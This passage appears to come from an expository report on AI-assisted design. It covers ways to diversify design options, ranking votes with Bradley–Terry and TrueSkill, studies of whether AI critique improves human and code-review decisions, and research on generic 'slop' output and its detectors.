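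The agent can only help a person compare if its versions really differ. Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, at Google Labs, asked a design agent five times for the home screen of a meditation app. All five versions had a light sage-green palette and the same headline font. The researchers therefore added a planning step in which the model proposes a safe, a premium and an experimental theme, each with a weight *p* for how conventional it is. A separate program then draws one at random:

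chance of drawing option *k* = *p*ₖ^(1/τ) / the sum of *p*^(1/τ) over all options

A higher temperature τ makes unusual options more likely. With weights of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, the experimental theme comes up 10% of the time at τ = 1, 16% at τ = 1.5 and 27% at τ = 5. On 83 short requests, each repeated five times, the agent had always used one option. At τ = 2 it used 2.87 of the three on average, and the screens looked noticeably less alike.

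The new versions mostly had different colours, fonts and styling on similar layouts. For a clinic, that would mean the same calendar in green, blue and grey, and the manager could compare them all without finding out that her patients need something other than a calendar.

Google then tested themes and images drawn in this way on live users for 54 days, covering 3.39 million tasks. People asked for corrections in 38% of conversations, with or without the extra variety. With the variety, they gave 14.6% fewer thumbs-down ratings, but the uncertainty ranged from a 33% fall to a 4% rise. The planning step also made the tool slightly slower and caused a few more errors. Users saw only the design the program drew, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they saw all three and picked one.

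In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) used comparisons to learn what individual users like. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of AI-made phone screens. A new user judges eight pairs, which takes two or three minutes, and the system works out which mixture of the twenty people's preferences those choices resemble. It then uses that mixture to rank future designs. Twelve new users preferred the results to those from every other method tried, including one that gave the model the users' own written descriptions of what they liked.

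This is evidence for Polanyi's point, since the users' choices apparently contained something their descriptions left out. Peng and colleagues asked users to choose between pairs of designs because this takes less effort than scoring each one and can bring out preferences that people find hard to put into words. But the twelve users were judging what they liked, not predicting what would work for others. The system also assists only for the first eight choices, then does the ranking itself.

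### From votes to a ranking

When several people compare several designs, somebody has to combine their votes. A standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a strength, and the chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If page A has a strength of 3 and page B a strength of 1, A should win 3/4 of the votes between them. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same share.

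In practice, people start with the votes and work back to the strengths. Suppose 60 people vote on each pair of three pages. A beats B by 45 to 15, A beats C by 36 to 24, and C beats B by 40 to 20. One way to find the strengths is to start every page at 1 and keep applying this rule:

new strength = total wins / the sum, over opponents, of (votes in that pairing / the two current strengths added together)

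A has 81 wins, so its first new strength is 81 / (60/2 + 60/2), or 1.35. B gets 0.58 and C gets 1.07. With more rounds, the strengths of A, B and C settle at a ratio of 3 to 1 to 2. The model can also predict votes that nobody has cast. A beats C at odds of 3 to 2 and C beats B at 2 to 1, so multiplying the two gives odds of 3 to 1 for A against B.

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) ranked ten AI website builders with a related method called TrueSkill, which estimates each tool's strength and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every vote. The tools built sites for 30 written briefs, and a panel of 194 designers, developers and researchers cast 4,075 votes. For each pair of sites, they were asked, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" They couldn't see which tool had made a site, had to view each site in full before voting, and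 couldn't call a tie.

A tool called Orchids came first with 67.5% of the votes in its comparisons, and Replit came last with 38.9%. The uncertainty ranges for first and second place overlap, and the tools in the middle are too close to separate. All the sites date from August 2025, so the order is weak evidence about today's tools. The researchers included no sites by human designers, so a client can't tell from the ranking whether even the winner is good enough. A tool for choosing therefore needs a "none of these" button, so that the client can reject every option.

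The model also assumes that one number per option is enough, which fails when people want different things. Suppose the clinic gives one vote each to the doctors, the receptionist and the patients, who rank three of the pages as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Reason for visit first | Phone number on top | Next three free times |
| Receptionist | Next three free times | Reason for visit first | Phone number on top |
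| Patients | Phone number on top | Next three free times | Reason for visit first |

The reason page beats the phone page by two votes to one, the phone page beats the free-times page, and the free-times page beats the reason page. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength. If the manager instead runs a knockout, where the winner of the first pair meets the remaining page, the page that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

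### How the clinic might choose

Order can also affect a single person's choices. The page on the left may have an advantage, which is why Jung and colleagues placed the sites at random. The first page the manager sees may also become the standard by which she judges the rest. She can look at each pair twice, with the sides swapped, and count it as a tie if she picks a different page the second time.

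The number of options matters too, because *n* options make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three pages make three pairs, six make 15 and 20 make 190. Jung and colleagues split the voting into sessions of 30 pairs and recommended a day between sessions to keep people attentive. Peng's participants needed two and a half to four hours for their 600 pairs, or roughly 15 to 24 seconds each, but they were only looking at screens, which is quicker than trying to book an appointment.

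Another way to handle many versions is to make them one after another, so that no one has to compare them all at once. According to pakodas, in *How to Be a 30x AI Engineer with a Taste*, Boris Cherny built about 20 prototypes of Claude Code's to-do list this way in two days. He tried a list within the conversation, a drawer and a display at the bottom of the screen, among others, before attaching the list to the symbol that shows Claude is working. This is closer to Dow's serial method, which did worse, but Cherny avoided its main danger by changing the whole form and not just the details.

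For the clinic, three pages are probably enough if they differ in what the patient does first. The manager should specify this difference herself, because if she asks only for "three options", the agent may vary only the colours. So she asks for one page that offers the next three free times, one that opens on a monthly calendar, and one that puts the phone number at the top.

pakodas recommends a weekly exercise of comparing two examples of the same thing and writing "this is better because" instead of "I prefer this". The manager writes a reason for each page she turns down. She rejects the phone page because it would send more calls to reception first thing in the morning, when the receptionist already can't answer them all. She rejects the calendar because most patients want the earliest appointment and would have to search through a month of mostly full days to find it.

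By comparing the pages, she also notices a gap in the one she prefers. A patient whose daughter can drive her only on Thursdays could find a Thursday on the calendar, but the next three free times might all be on a Monday. So she keeps the free-times page, has the agent add a link to other days, and watches a few patients use it without showing them the alternatives. She can also check her reasons after the launch. If most patients follow the link to other days, she was probably wrong about the calendar, and if many give up and search for the phone number, she should reconsider where she put it.

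## Whether AI critique improves a person's decisions

The clinic's manager chose her booking page by comparing three versions, but she could also have asked an AI model to criticise her choice. Many assisting tools offer this kind of criticism. Their makers usually expect a person who hears it to decide better than she would have alone. They often also expect her to decide better than the model would have without her, which is much less certain. If she doesn't, a replacing tool would choose better, and the only reasons to keep her involved would be responsibility or her sense of ownership.

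### The person, the AI and both together

A proper test needs three scores on the same tasks: the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Researchers call a person and an AI *complementary* if together they beat the better of the two:

gain over the person = score together − person's score alone

complementarity = score together − the higher of the two scores alone

Suppose the manager and a model each pick the better page in 100 pairs. She is right 60 times and the model is right 75 times. They are both right about 50 pairs and both wrong about 15. They disagree about the other 35, and the model is right about 25 of those. If the manager sees the model's answers and has the final say, she has to settle at least 26 of the 35 disagreements correctly to beat the model, even though she is the weaker judge. If she settled all 35 correctly, she would score 85, because comparing answers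 doesn't help with the 15 pairs they both get wrong.

People usually fall short of this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two:

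| Experiments | Together, compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between it and the loss on decision tasks is statistically significant. Picking one of three booking pages is a decision, while revising a page after criticism is closer to creation, so a critic may help the manager more after she has chosen.

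The last two rows matter more for the dispute about tools. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and people advised by the AI with 69%. When the task was identifying birds in pictures, with the same set-up, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, AI advice helps people least with the tasks where they need it most. The A/B-test practitioners in Dooskin's study did no better than chance, so they would be poorly placed to overrule a model that predicts such tests well.

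Most of these experiments used older AI that classified things or made predictions. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the first analysis. Again, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the pair did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although that comparison was exploratory. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and because they accepted only peer-reviewed work, the newest models are largely missing. Stronger models would help people more, but they would also raise the score that the pair has to beat.

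By contrast, one large dataset suggests that conversation with AI improves people's answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. People alone got 55.5% right. Conversation with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Conversation with a small Llama model, which scored 39% alone, raised it by an estimated 16 points. People improved even on questions the model couldn't answer by itself.

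Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with this advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks and different AI, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. But a person who can reply can point out something the model missed or ask it to justify a step, and may get a right answer that the model wouldn't have produced alone. Both models are now old, and all the questions had an answer key, unlike the manager's choice of page.

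### When the adviser is wrong

*Over-reliance* means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Weber, who built an exam-grading program without writing code, recorded an unusually clear case of over-reliance.

Weber had asked her AI assistant to split a large file into smaller parts, and she proposed also moving the scoring rules into a *domain model*, a part of a program that holds the rules of its subject so that every screen can use the same copy. The assistant advised against it as over-engineering for a program of that size. Weber took the advice, and the screens kept their own copies of the rules. That afternoon the program gained a second way of grading. The new rules had to be added to each screen's copy separately, the copies stopped matching, and about fifteen screens gave wrong or empty results without warning. The rules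 went into a single module that night.

Weber and colleagues note that asking for this check took almost no effort and that Weber did ask, but she let the answer override her own judgement. The better design was her idea, so a lack of knowledge can't explain this. The advice probably persuaded her because it sounded like good practice. Engineers warn each other against elaborate designs for small programs, and the assistant might have been right if the program had only one way of grading. But the assistant didn't state that condition. If it had, she could have checked it against her own plans.

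Having the final say didn't protect her. She could have rejected the advice, as users can in nearly all the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, but the assistant had given her a conclusion and little she could use to check it.

### What different critics ask of a person

Designers of assisting tools have tried several ways of making people examine advice. Each asks the clinic's manager to do something different with the page she prefers, the one with the next three free times:

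| Form of critique | What the tool gives her | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The calendar page is better." | Accept or overrule it |
| List of faults | "The link to other days is too faint." | Check each fault and decide whether it matters |
| Evidence on each option | Points for and against all three pages | Weigh the points |
| Provocation | "What would a patient do who can only come on Thursdays?" | Answer the question |
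| Answer first | Nothing until she has recorded her own choice | Decide, then reconsider |

The one-way advice that Riedl and Weidmann analysed consisted of a verdict and an explanation. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argued against designs like this. He thinks people given a recommendation either accept it or ignore it, and seldom engage with the reasons. In his alternative, *evaluative AI*, the person decides which options to consider, and the tool gives evidence for and against each one without recommending any. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on judgements about house prices. People decided more accurately with the evidence than with a recommendation and relied less on the AI, though they also rejected good advice slightly more often.

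Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI tools to challenge their users. In *"It Makes You Think"* (2025), he, Drosos and others tested *provocations*, which are short texts that criticise an AI's suggestions and propose alternatives. Twenty-four people drew up shortlists with AI help, and those who saw provocations showed signs of more critical thinking. This is encouraging, but thinking more critically about a shortlist does not necessarily improve it.

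In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice. The 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one version, people answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for it, and in a third they had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its design by user satisfaction could easily pick one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

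### Critics of code

AI critique of software usually takes the form of a list of faults, and OpenAI ran the best-known early test of this approach. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to criticise code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques like those that ranked highly.

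CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also had people start from CriticGPT's critique and edit it:

| | Finding the serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
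|---|---|---|
| People alone | Least complete | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much more complete | Most |
| Both together | About as complete as CriticGPT | In between |

Whether this counts as complementarity depends on how much harm a false alarm does. People added little to the critic's ability to find bugs, but they removed some of its mistakes. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. The test is from an earlier period and used short pieces of code with no surrounding project, so it doesn't show whether people still improve on the best critics.

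In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied how a list of faults affects the person reading it. Twenty-nine developers reviewed small programs containing planted faults. Some started from scratch and others from a review by ChatGPT, which had found 42% of the faults on average. Working alone, the developers typically found 50%. Starting from ChatGPT's review, they also reached 50%, although they would have reached about 71% if they had kept everything in it and found half of what it missed.

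The developers who had ChatGPT's review mostly looked at the code it commented on. They reported more problems, but the extra ones were minor, and they saved no time. The researchers gave a third group a review that identified every planted fault and presented it as an AI's work. That group didn't save time either, because they still had to understand and check each comment. Tufano and colleagues suggest an answer-first design, in which people see the AI's review only after submitting their own.

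Studies inside companies have found mixed results. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved, but pull requests took longer to close. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta of a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed fix. Reviewers who saw the fixes took longer because they felt responsible for checking them too. When Meta showed the fixes to the code's author and collapsed them for the reviewer, the delay disappeared.

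Later studies are larger but aren't randomised. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Programmers adopted only 16.6% of the AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions, and the AI suggestions they adopted added more size and complexity to the code than the human ones did. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of pull requests. People can still like these tools. OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every internal pull request, and Trębacz reports 80% positive reactions in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, but names over-reliance as a risk.

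Resolved comments, adopted suggestions and positive reactions measure how people respond to a critic. They don't show whether the right changes went into the software, or whether the AI reviewer would have made the same decisions without them.

### When a critic is worth having

Critique is most useful when the person can check the point it raises, because AI reviewers can be wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but the researchers judged 55 wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Even with the best settings, the models accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Across all 810 reviews, they rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones.

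About one in six agent-written Django changes that pass the usual tests fail the stricter ones. At the average rates above, 1,000 such changes would turn out roughly like this:

| | AI reviewer objects | AI reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 167 wrong changes | 69 | 98 |
| 833 correct changes | 71 | 762 |

A programmer who can tell which objections are right examines only the 140 changes the reviewer objects to, out of 1,000, and stops 69 wrong ones without losing any good ones. A programmer who defers to every objection also stops 69 wrong changes but blocks 71 good ones. The reviewer's approval adds little assurance in either case, because 89% of the changes it accepts are correct, compared with 83% of all changes.

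The critic may be better than these numbers suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. (Shen's organisation, Trust My Bot, develops a tool that puts an AI reviewer in front of every change, though these results hardly advertise it.)

It also helps if the person and the critic make different mistakes. In the example of the 100 pairs of pages, the manager could add at most ten correct choices to the model's score, because she was right and the model wrong only ten times. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on old pull requests known to contain a bug. The best reviewer named 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the code was merged, but missed about a fifth of those that human reviewers had caught in the original review. Human and AI reviewers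 could therefore each catch bugs the other misses, although the researchers didn't test them together or count false alarms. The AI reviewers did considerably worse on a company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

Low overlap between reviewers can also be misleading. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT raised many issues that human reviewers had not, but only about 40% of them were meaningful. The essay *Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on the same 146 pull requests. Of all the places flagged, 93.4% were each flagged by only one reviewer. The reviewers may have had different strengths or raised different false alarms, and someone had to check each place to find out.

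A critic should also be able to report that nothing is wrong. One that always produces five comments will fill the list with trivial ones when the work is good, and the person reading it will learn to skim. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, compared comments by people and by an AI reviewer at Meta:

| Subject of the comment | People | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
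| Correctness and reliability | 44% | 26% |
| Security | 19% | 2% |
| Best practices and standards | 7% | 31% |
| Code design | 4% | 16% |

The comparison is somewhat biased against the AI. All the human comments had led to a change in the code, while the AI comments included some that everyone had ignored. When the researchers looked only at AI comments that programmers had acted on, the topics closely matched those of the human comments.

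Meta's newer critic, Spotlight, proposes possible problems and then discards any that fail a second check. Maddila and colleagues scored critics for flagging changes with a real problem and not flagging clean ones. Spotlight scored 0.58 on changes with problems, against 0.24 for the older reviewer. But the overall scores, 0.59 and 0.45, imply that Spotlight wrongly flagged about 38% of the clean changes, compared with about 5% for the older reviewer.

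Meta also began letting some programmers use these tools to approve their own changes without a colleague reviewing them first. The researchers attribute no defects to those changes, but programmers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Teams opted in and the numbers are small, so the difference may mean little. Still, it doesn't support the idea that an AI critic can replace a colleague's review.

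### Critics of interfaces

A programmer can often settle an objection to code by running the code. Objections to a page's design are harder to settle, and researchers have mostly measured whether designers approve of AI critique, not whether it leads to better pages.

In *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models*, Duan, Warner and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to build an automatic critic into the design program Figma and tested it with 12 expert designers. It was good at catching subtle errors and improving text, but its feedback became less useful over successive rounds. This would happen if the tool kept producing comments after the real faults had been fixed.

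To improve AI critics, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built *UICrit*, a collection of 3,059 critiques of 983 phone screens by seven experienced designers. Giving a model a few relevant examples from the collection, along with visual cues, improved its feedback by 55%. *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation* (2024) describes a method in which a model drafts comments, attaches each to a part of the screen, and then checks and revises them. Experts generally preferred these critiques to those from a simpler method, and on one measure they closed half the gap between that method's critiques and human ones. Attaching a comment to a part of the screen also makes it easier to check. But the seven designers behind *UICrit* have their own preferences, and a model that imitates them may criticise a page for departing from fashion.

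The clinic's manager wrote down her reasons for rejecting the other pages before she consulted any critic, so she has followed the answer-first design. She now asks a model for the strongest objections to her page and tells it that "none" is an acceptable answer. One objection is that the confirmation button is off the bottom of a small phone screen. She confirms this on her own phone in a few seconds and has it fixed. Another is that older patients will want more than three times to choose from. She can't check that by looking at the page, so she adds it to what she will watch for when patients try it. When she asks again, the model's only suggestion is a warmer shade of blue, so she stops asking.

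## Whether generic output can be detected, and what removing it achieves

Some assisting tools warn a person that a page or a text is generic, meaning that it repeats a model's default choices and would look much the same for any other project. People often call such work slop. A detector would help the clinic's manager if its warnings were reliable and if generic pages served her patients worse than other pages, but both are open to doubt.

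### Why models repeat themselves

The simplest explanation is the models' training data. Bootstrap and Tailwind, popular toolkits for styling web pages, had already made many sites look alike before generative AI. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, argue that a model trained on such pages will default to the same layouts. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) offers similar guesses about code: most models learn from overlapping collections of public code, their designs are similar, and some programming problems have few good solutions. In one case, Hamilton and Mimno traced an open model's frequent use of the name Elias and of lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its later training data, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026).

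Preference training probably adds to the problem. After a model has learned to predict text, its makers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and measured how predictable each answer was to a model without preference training. The more predictable answers tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. The estimated weight of familiarity, α, was 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias. (Two equally correct answers may still differ in quality. If the familiar one was also easier to read, some of this "bias" was good judgement.)

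Even a modest bias can narrow a model's output a lot. *Verbalized Sampling* derives what happens when several answers are equally good. If the model chose option *k* with probability *p*ₖ before preference training, then afterwards:

chance of option *k* = *p*ₖ^γ / the sum of *p*^γ over all options, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β is how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model would make three equally good layouts 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and γ is 3. After training it makes them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. The first layout gains because it is more familiar, without anyone having to think it is better. Ties like this are common when all the options work.

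Training doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary more than they should on some data, and that certain families of models lose most of their variety earlier, when they learn from example answers.

Users also contribute to the sameness by leaving the colours, fonts and layout to the model. Shin and colleagues describe how people without design training then accept the first result that seems good enough, partly because they lack the confidence to challenge it. The clinic's manager sees one page, which may look good to her. She would notice the sameness only if she saw the pages other clinics got from the same model.

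An early experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), as described in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that help from AI could make stories more similar to each other. It could also improve the ratings of individual stories, which gave each writer a good reason to accept the help.

### How alike the output is

The best-known measurement of how similar models' answers are comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means two answers are practically the same. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers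 from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison by finding pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, for example time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested. (The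 current version of Jiang's paper describes the random pairs as only a guide to the scale.)

Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they still do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but did not use the results because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

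The evidence that AI has increased sameness is thinner for web design. Shin and colleagues reviewed 63 sources and tried six tools, which can identify risks but not measure them. In one of their examples, a model generated a minimalist page for a Japanese retail chain and explained the style as a cultural preference, although Japanese websites tend to be dense. *InfiniteWeb* (2026), a paper on a system that makes websites for training agents, also reports that models tend to give sites similar styles. Google's five sage-green meditation apps fit this pattern.

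But websites were converging long before this. The Conversation's *Yes, websites really are starting to look more similar* reports that differences between sites peaked between 2008 and 2010, and differences in layout then fell by more than 30% by 2016. The research paper behind that article, *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design*, notes that some people welcome the similarity because it makes the web easier to use, while others think it stifles creativity.

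Similarity is even less obviously a fault in code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) concludes in its subtitle that AI makes syntax more alike but not necessarily semantics, so programs may look more alike without doing the same thing in the same way. Maintainers often ask contributors to follow a project's conventions, so code that looks like the rest of the project may be what they want.

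### Three detectors

Show HN is the part of the discussion site Hacker News where people present things they have made. Adrian Krebs, like many programmers, thought that a lot of the new projects there had a sterile look, and he tried to measure it. He asked designers which signs they associated with AI, and *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns* describes the detector he built from their answers. The signs include purple colour schemes, a small badge above the main headline, rows of identical cards with an icon on top, and cards with a coloured border along one edge.

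The detector loads each site in a headless browser, which is a browser without a window that a program controls. A script then reads the page's structure and styles and runs 16 fixed checks. Krebs deliberately didn't show screenshots to an AI judge. As a result, the same page always gets the same score, and its owner can find out exactly which element caused it. He ran the checks on 1,590 recent submissions:

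| Patterns found | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more | 347 | 22% |
| Two or three | 508 | 32% |
| None or one | 735 | 46% |

Most of these signs concern a page's surface appearance. If models opened every clinic's page with a monthly calendar, the detector would miss the repetition as long as the colours and fonts varied.

Impeccable, the set of design instructions with commands for steering an agent, has a larger detector. Impeccable's *Slop* lists 46 patterns. Fixed rules find 41 of them, for example by checking whether heading sizes are at least 1.25 times apart. The other five need a model's review because they depend on purpose or overall impression. A program can find a frosted-glass effect, but deciding whether it is only decoration takes judgement. An earlier catalogue, Impeccable's *Anti-patterns*, had 25 fixed rules and 13 that needed a model, so ordinary code now handles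 a larger share of the checks, as also happened in Davis's twelve-week project.

The catalogue usefully separates signs of AI from general mistakes. It labels 31 patterns "AI slop", such as gradient text and cream backgrounds, and 15 "Quality", such as text with too little contrast or lines too long to read comfortably. Pale grey text is hard for a patient with poor eyesight to read, whether a person or an AI chose the colour.

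Detectors for writing work in much the same way. Willison (2026), in *LLM cliché highlighter*, describes a small tool that he had a model build after reading too many articles full of phrases like "no fluff, no filler, no jargon". It highlights about ten such patterns in any text and lists the matches. It doesn't identify who wrote the text or rate its quality.

A single match means very little. Burke, in *Field notes*, ran a similar counter on his own writing, including a thesis from 2001. One sentence it caught listed three drives, "hunger, pain avoidance, and curiosity", because there were three to list. His old prose had at most one match per 1,000 words, while his collections of slop had between four and 58. The count separates these texts well, though he compared only one person's writing with texts already known to be slop.

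### What a flag is evidence of

Suppose a detector flags 40% of the pages that AI designed and 5% of the pages that people designed. (These rates are assumptions, not Krebs's results.) How far to trust a flag depends on how common AI-designed pages are. With 2,000 pages:

| | Half are AI-designed | One in twenty is AI-designed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-designed pages flagged | 400 of 1,000 | 40 of 100 |
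| Other pages flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Flags that are right | 89% | 30% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Most of its flags might well be right on Show HN, where coding agents have greatly increased the number of submissions, but most would be wrong on a site where nearly everybody still designs by hand. The detector misses 60% of AI-designed pages in both cases, so a clean result isn't strong evidence that a person designed the page.

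Krebs reports that a manual check put his false positives at "maybe 5-10%", which can mean two things. If 5% to 10% of flags are wrong, then 17 to 35 of the 347 high-scoring sites were flagged wrongly. But if the detector wrongly flags 5% to 10% of the sites that people designed, the number of errors depends on how many such sites there are. If people designed half of the 1,590 sites, 40 to 80 of the high scores are wrong, or up to 23% of them. If people designed nine in ten, up to 41% are wrong.

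Krebs could see whether a page had a coloured border, but he usually couldn't tell who had designed it. So his figure may only measure how well the checks find the patterns, not how well the patterns identify AI. He could learn more by running the same 16 checks on archived Show HN pages from, say, 2019. If 15% of those had four or more patterns, today's 22% would be much less striking.

Much of the confusion about detectors comes from treating three claims as one:

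| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| AI designed the page | The project's history, or an honest answer from its owner |
| The page is generic | Comparing it with what the model makes for other projects |
| The page is bad | Watching people use it |

A page can satisfy any one of these without the others. Somebody who used an unmodified Bootstrap template in 2014 made a generic page without AI. *Slop detection, not AI detection* (2026) makes the same distinction for writing, since AI can produce an excellent piece and a person can produce a polished one without substance. Krebs considers the pages he flagged "just uninspired" rather than bad, and points out that people never used fancy design to find out whether a business idea was any good.

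Impeccable's documentation is less careful about this. It includes an "AI Slop Test", in which the maker imagines telling somebody that AI made the interface. If that person would believe it immediately, the documentation says, "that's the problem." This treats looking like AI as a fault in itself. It could be one if visitors take it as a sign that the owner didn't care, and a new company asking strangers for their card details might lose some of them that way. The clinic's patients, though, already know their doctors, and the manager doesn't need a detector to know that AI made the page.

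### When agents learn the list

The main objection to these detectors is that publishing a list of signs changes what agents do. An agent told to avoid purple will probably use its next most likely colour instead. In the example of the three layouts, the trained model makes the first one 78% of the time. If that layout is banned, it makes the second one 77% of the time. The pages then look different from last year's but are almost as similar to one another as before.

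Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this with the names of characters in stories, which are easier to count than styles. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories and measured the chance that two characters picked at random shared a name. That chance averaged 7.3% without any intervention. In one condition, each model had to avoid its own 20 most common names. Repetition of those names almost vanished, but the models began repeating others, and one used Hemlock 44 times. The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing one part of a balloon makes another part swell.

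The ban worked better than their description suggests. The new favourites raised the chance of a match by only about one percentage point, and the total chance still fell by more than three quarters, to 1.6%. The bigger problem was quality. In the English stories, the share of characters with a real first name, according to American birth records, fell from 52% to 20%, because the models avoided their clichés partly by making up strange names.

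Keeping a running count of names worked better. The model proposed five sets of names for each story, and a program rejected sets with names that had already become too common. The chance of a match fell to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were real. The model generated 3.3 times as much text as it did when writing the story directly, and the method needs a record of earlier stories. The clinic has only one booking page, so it can't keep such a count, but a company whose tool makes thousands of pages could.

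Three readers showed no clear preference for the improved stories when they compared pairs without knowing how the names were chosen. They preferred the names chosen with the running count in six of the eight pairs where they reached a majority, but on creativity they preferred the ordinary stories in seven of ten. With so few pairs, neither result differs significantly from chance. A 95% reduction in repeated names is a large change across thousands of stories, but someone who reads only one has no reason to care that Elias appears in many others.

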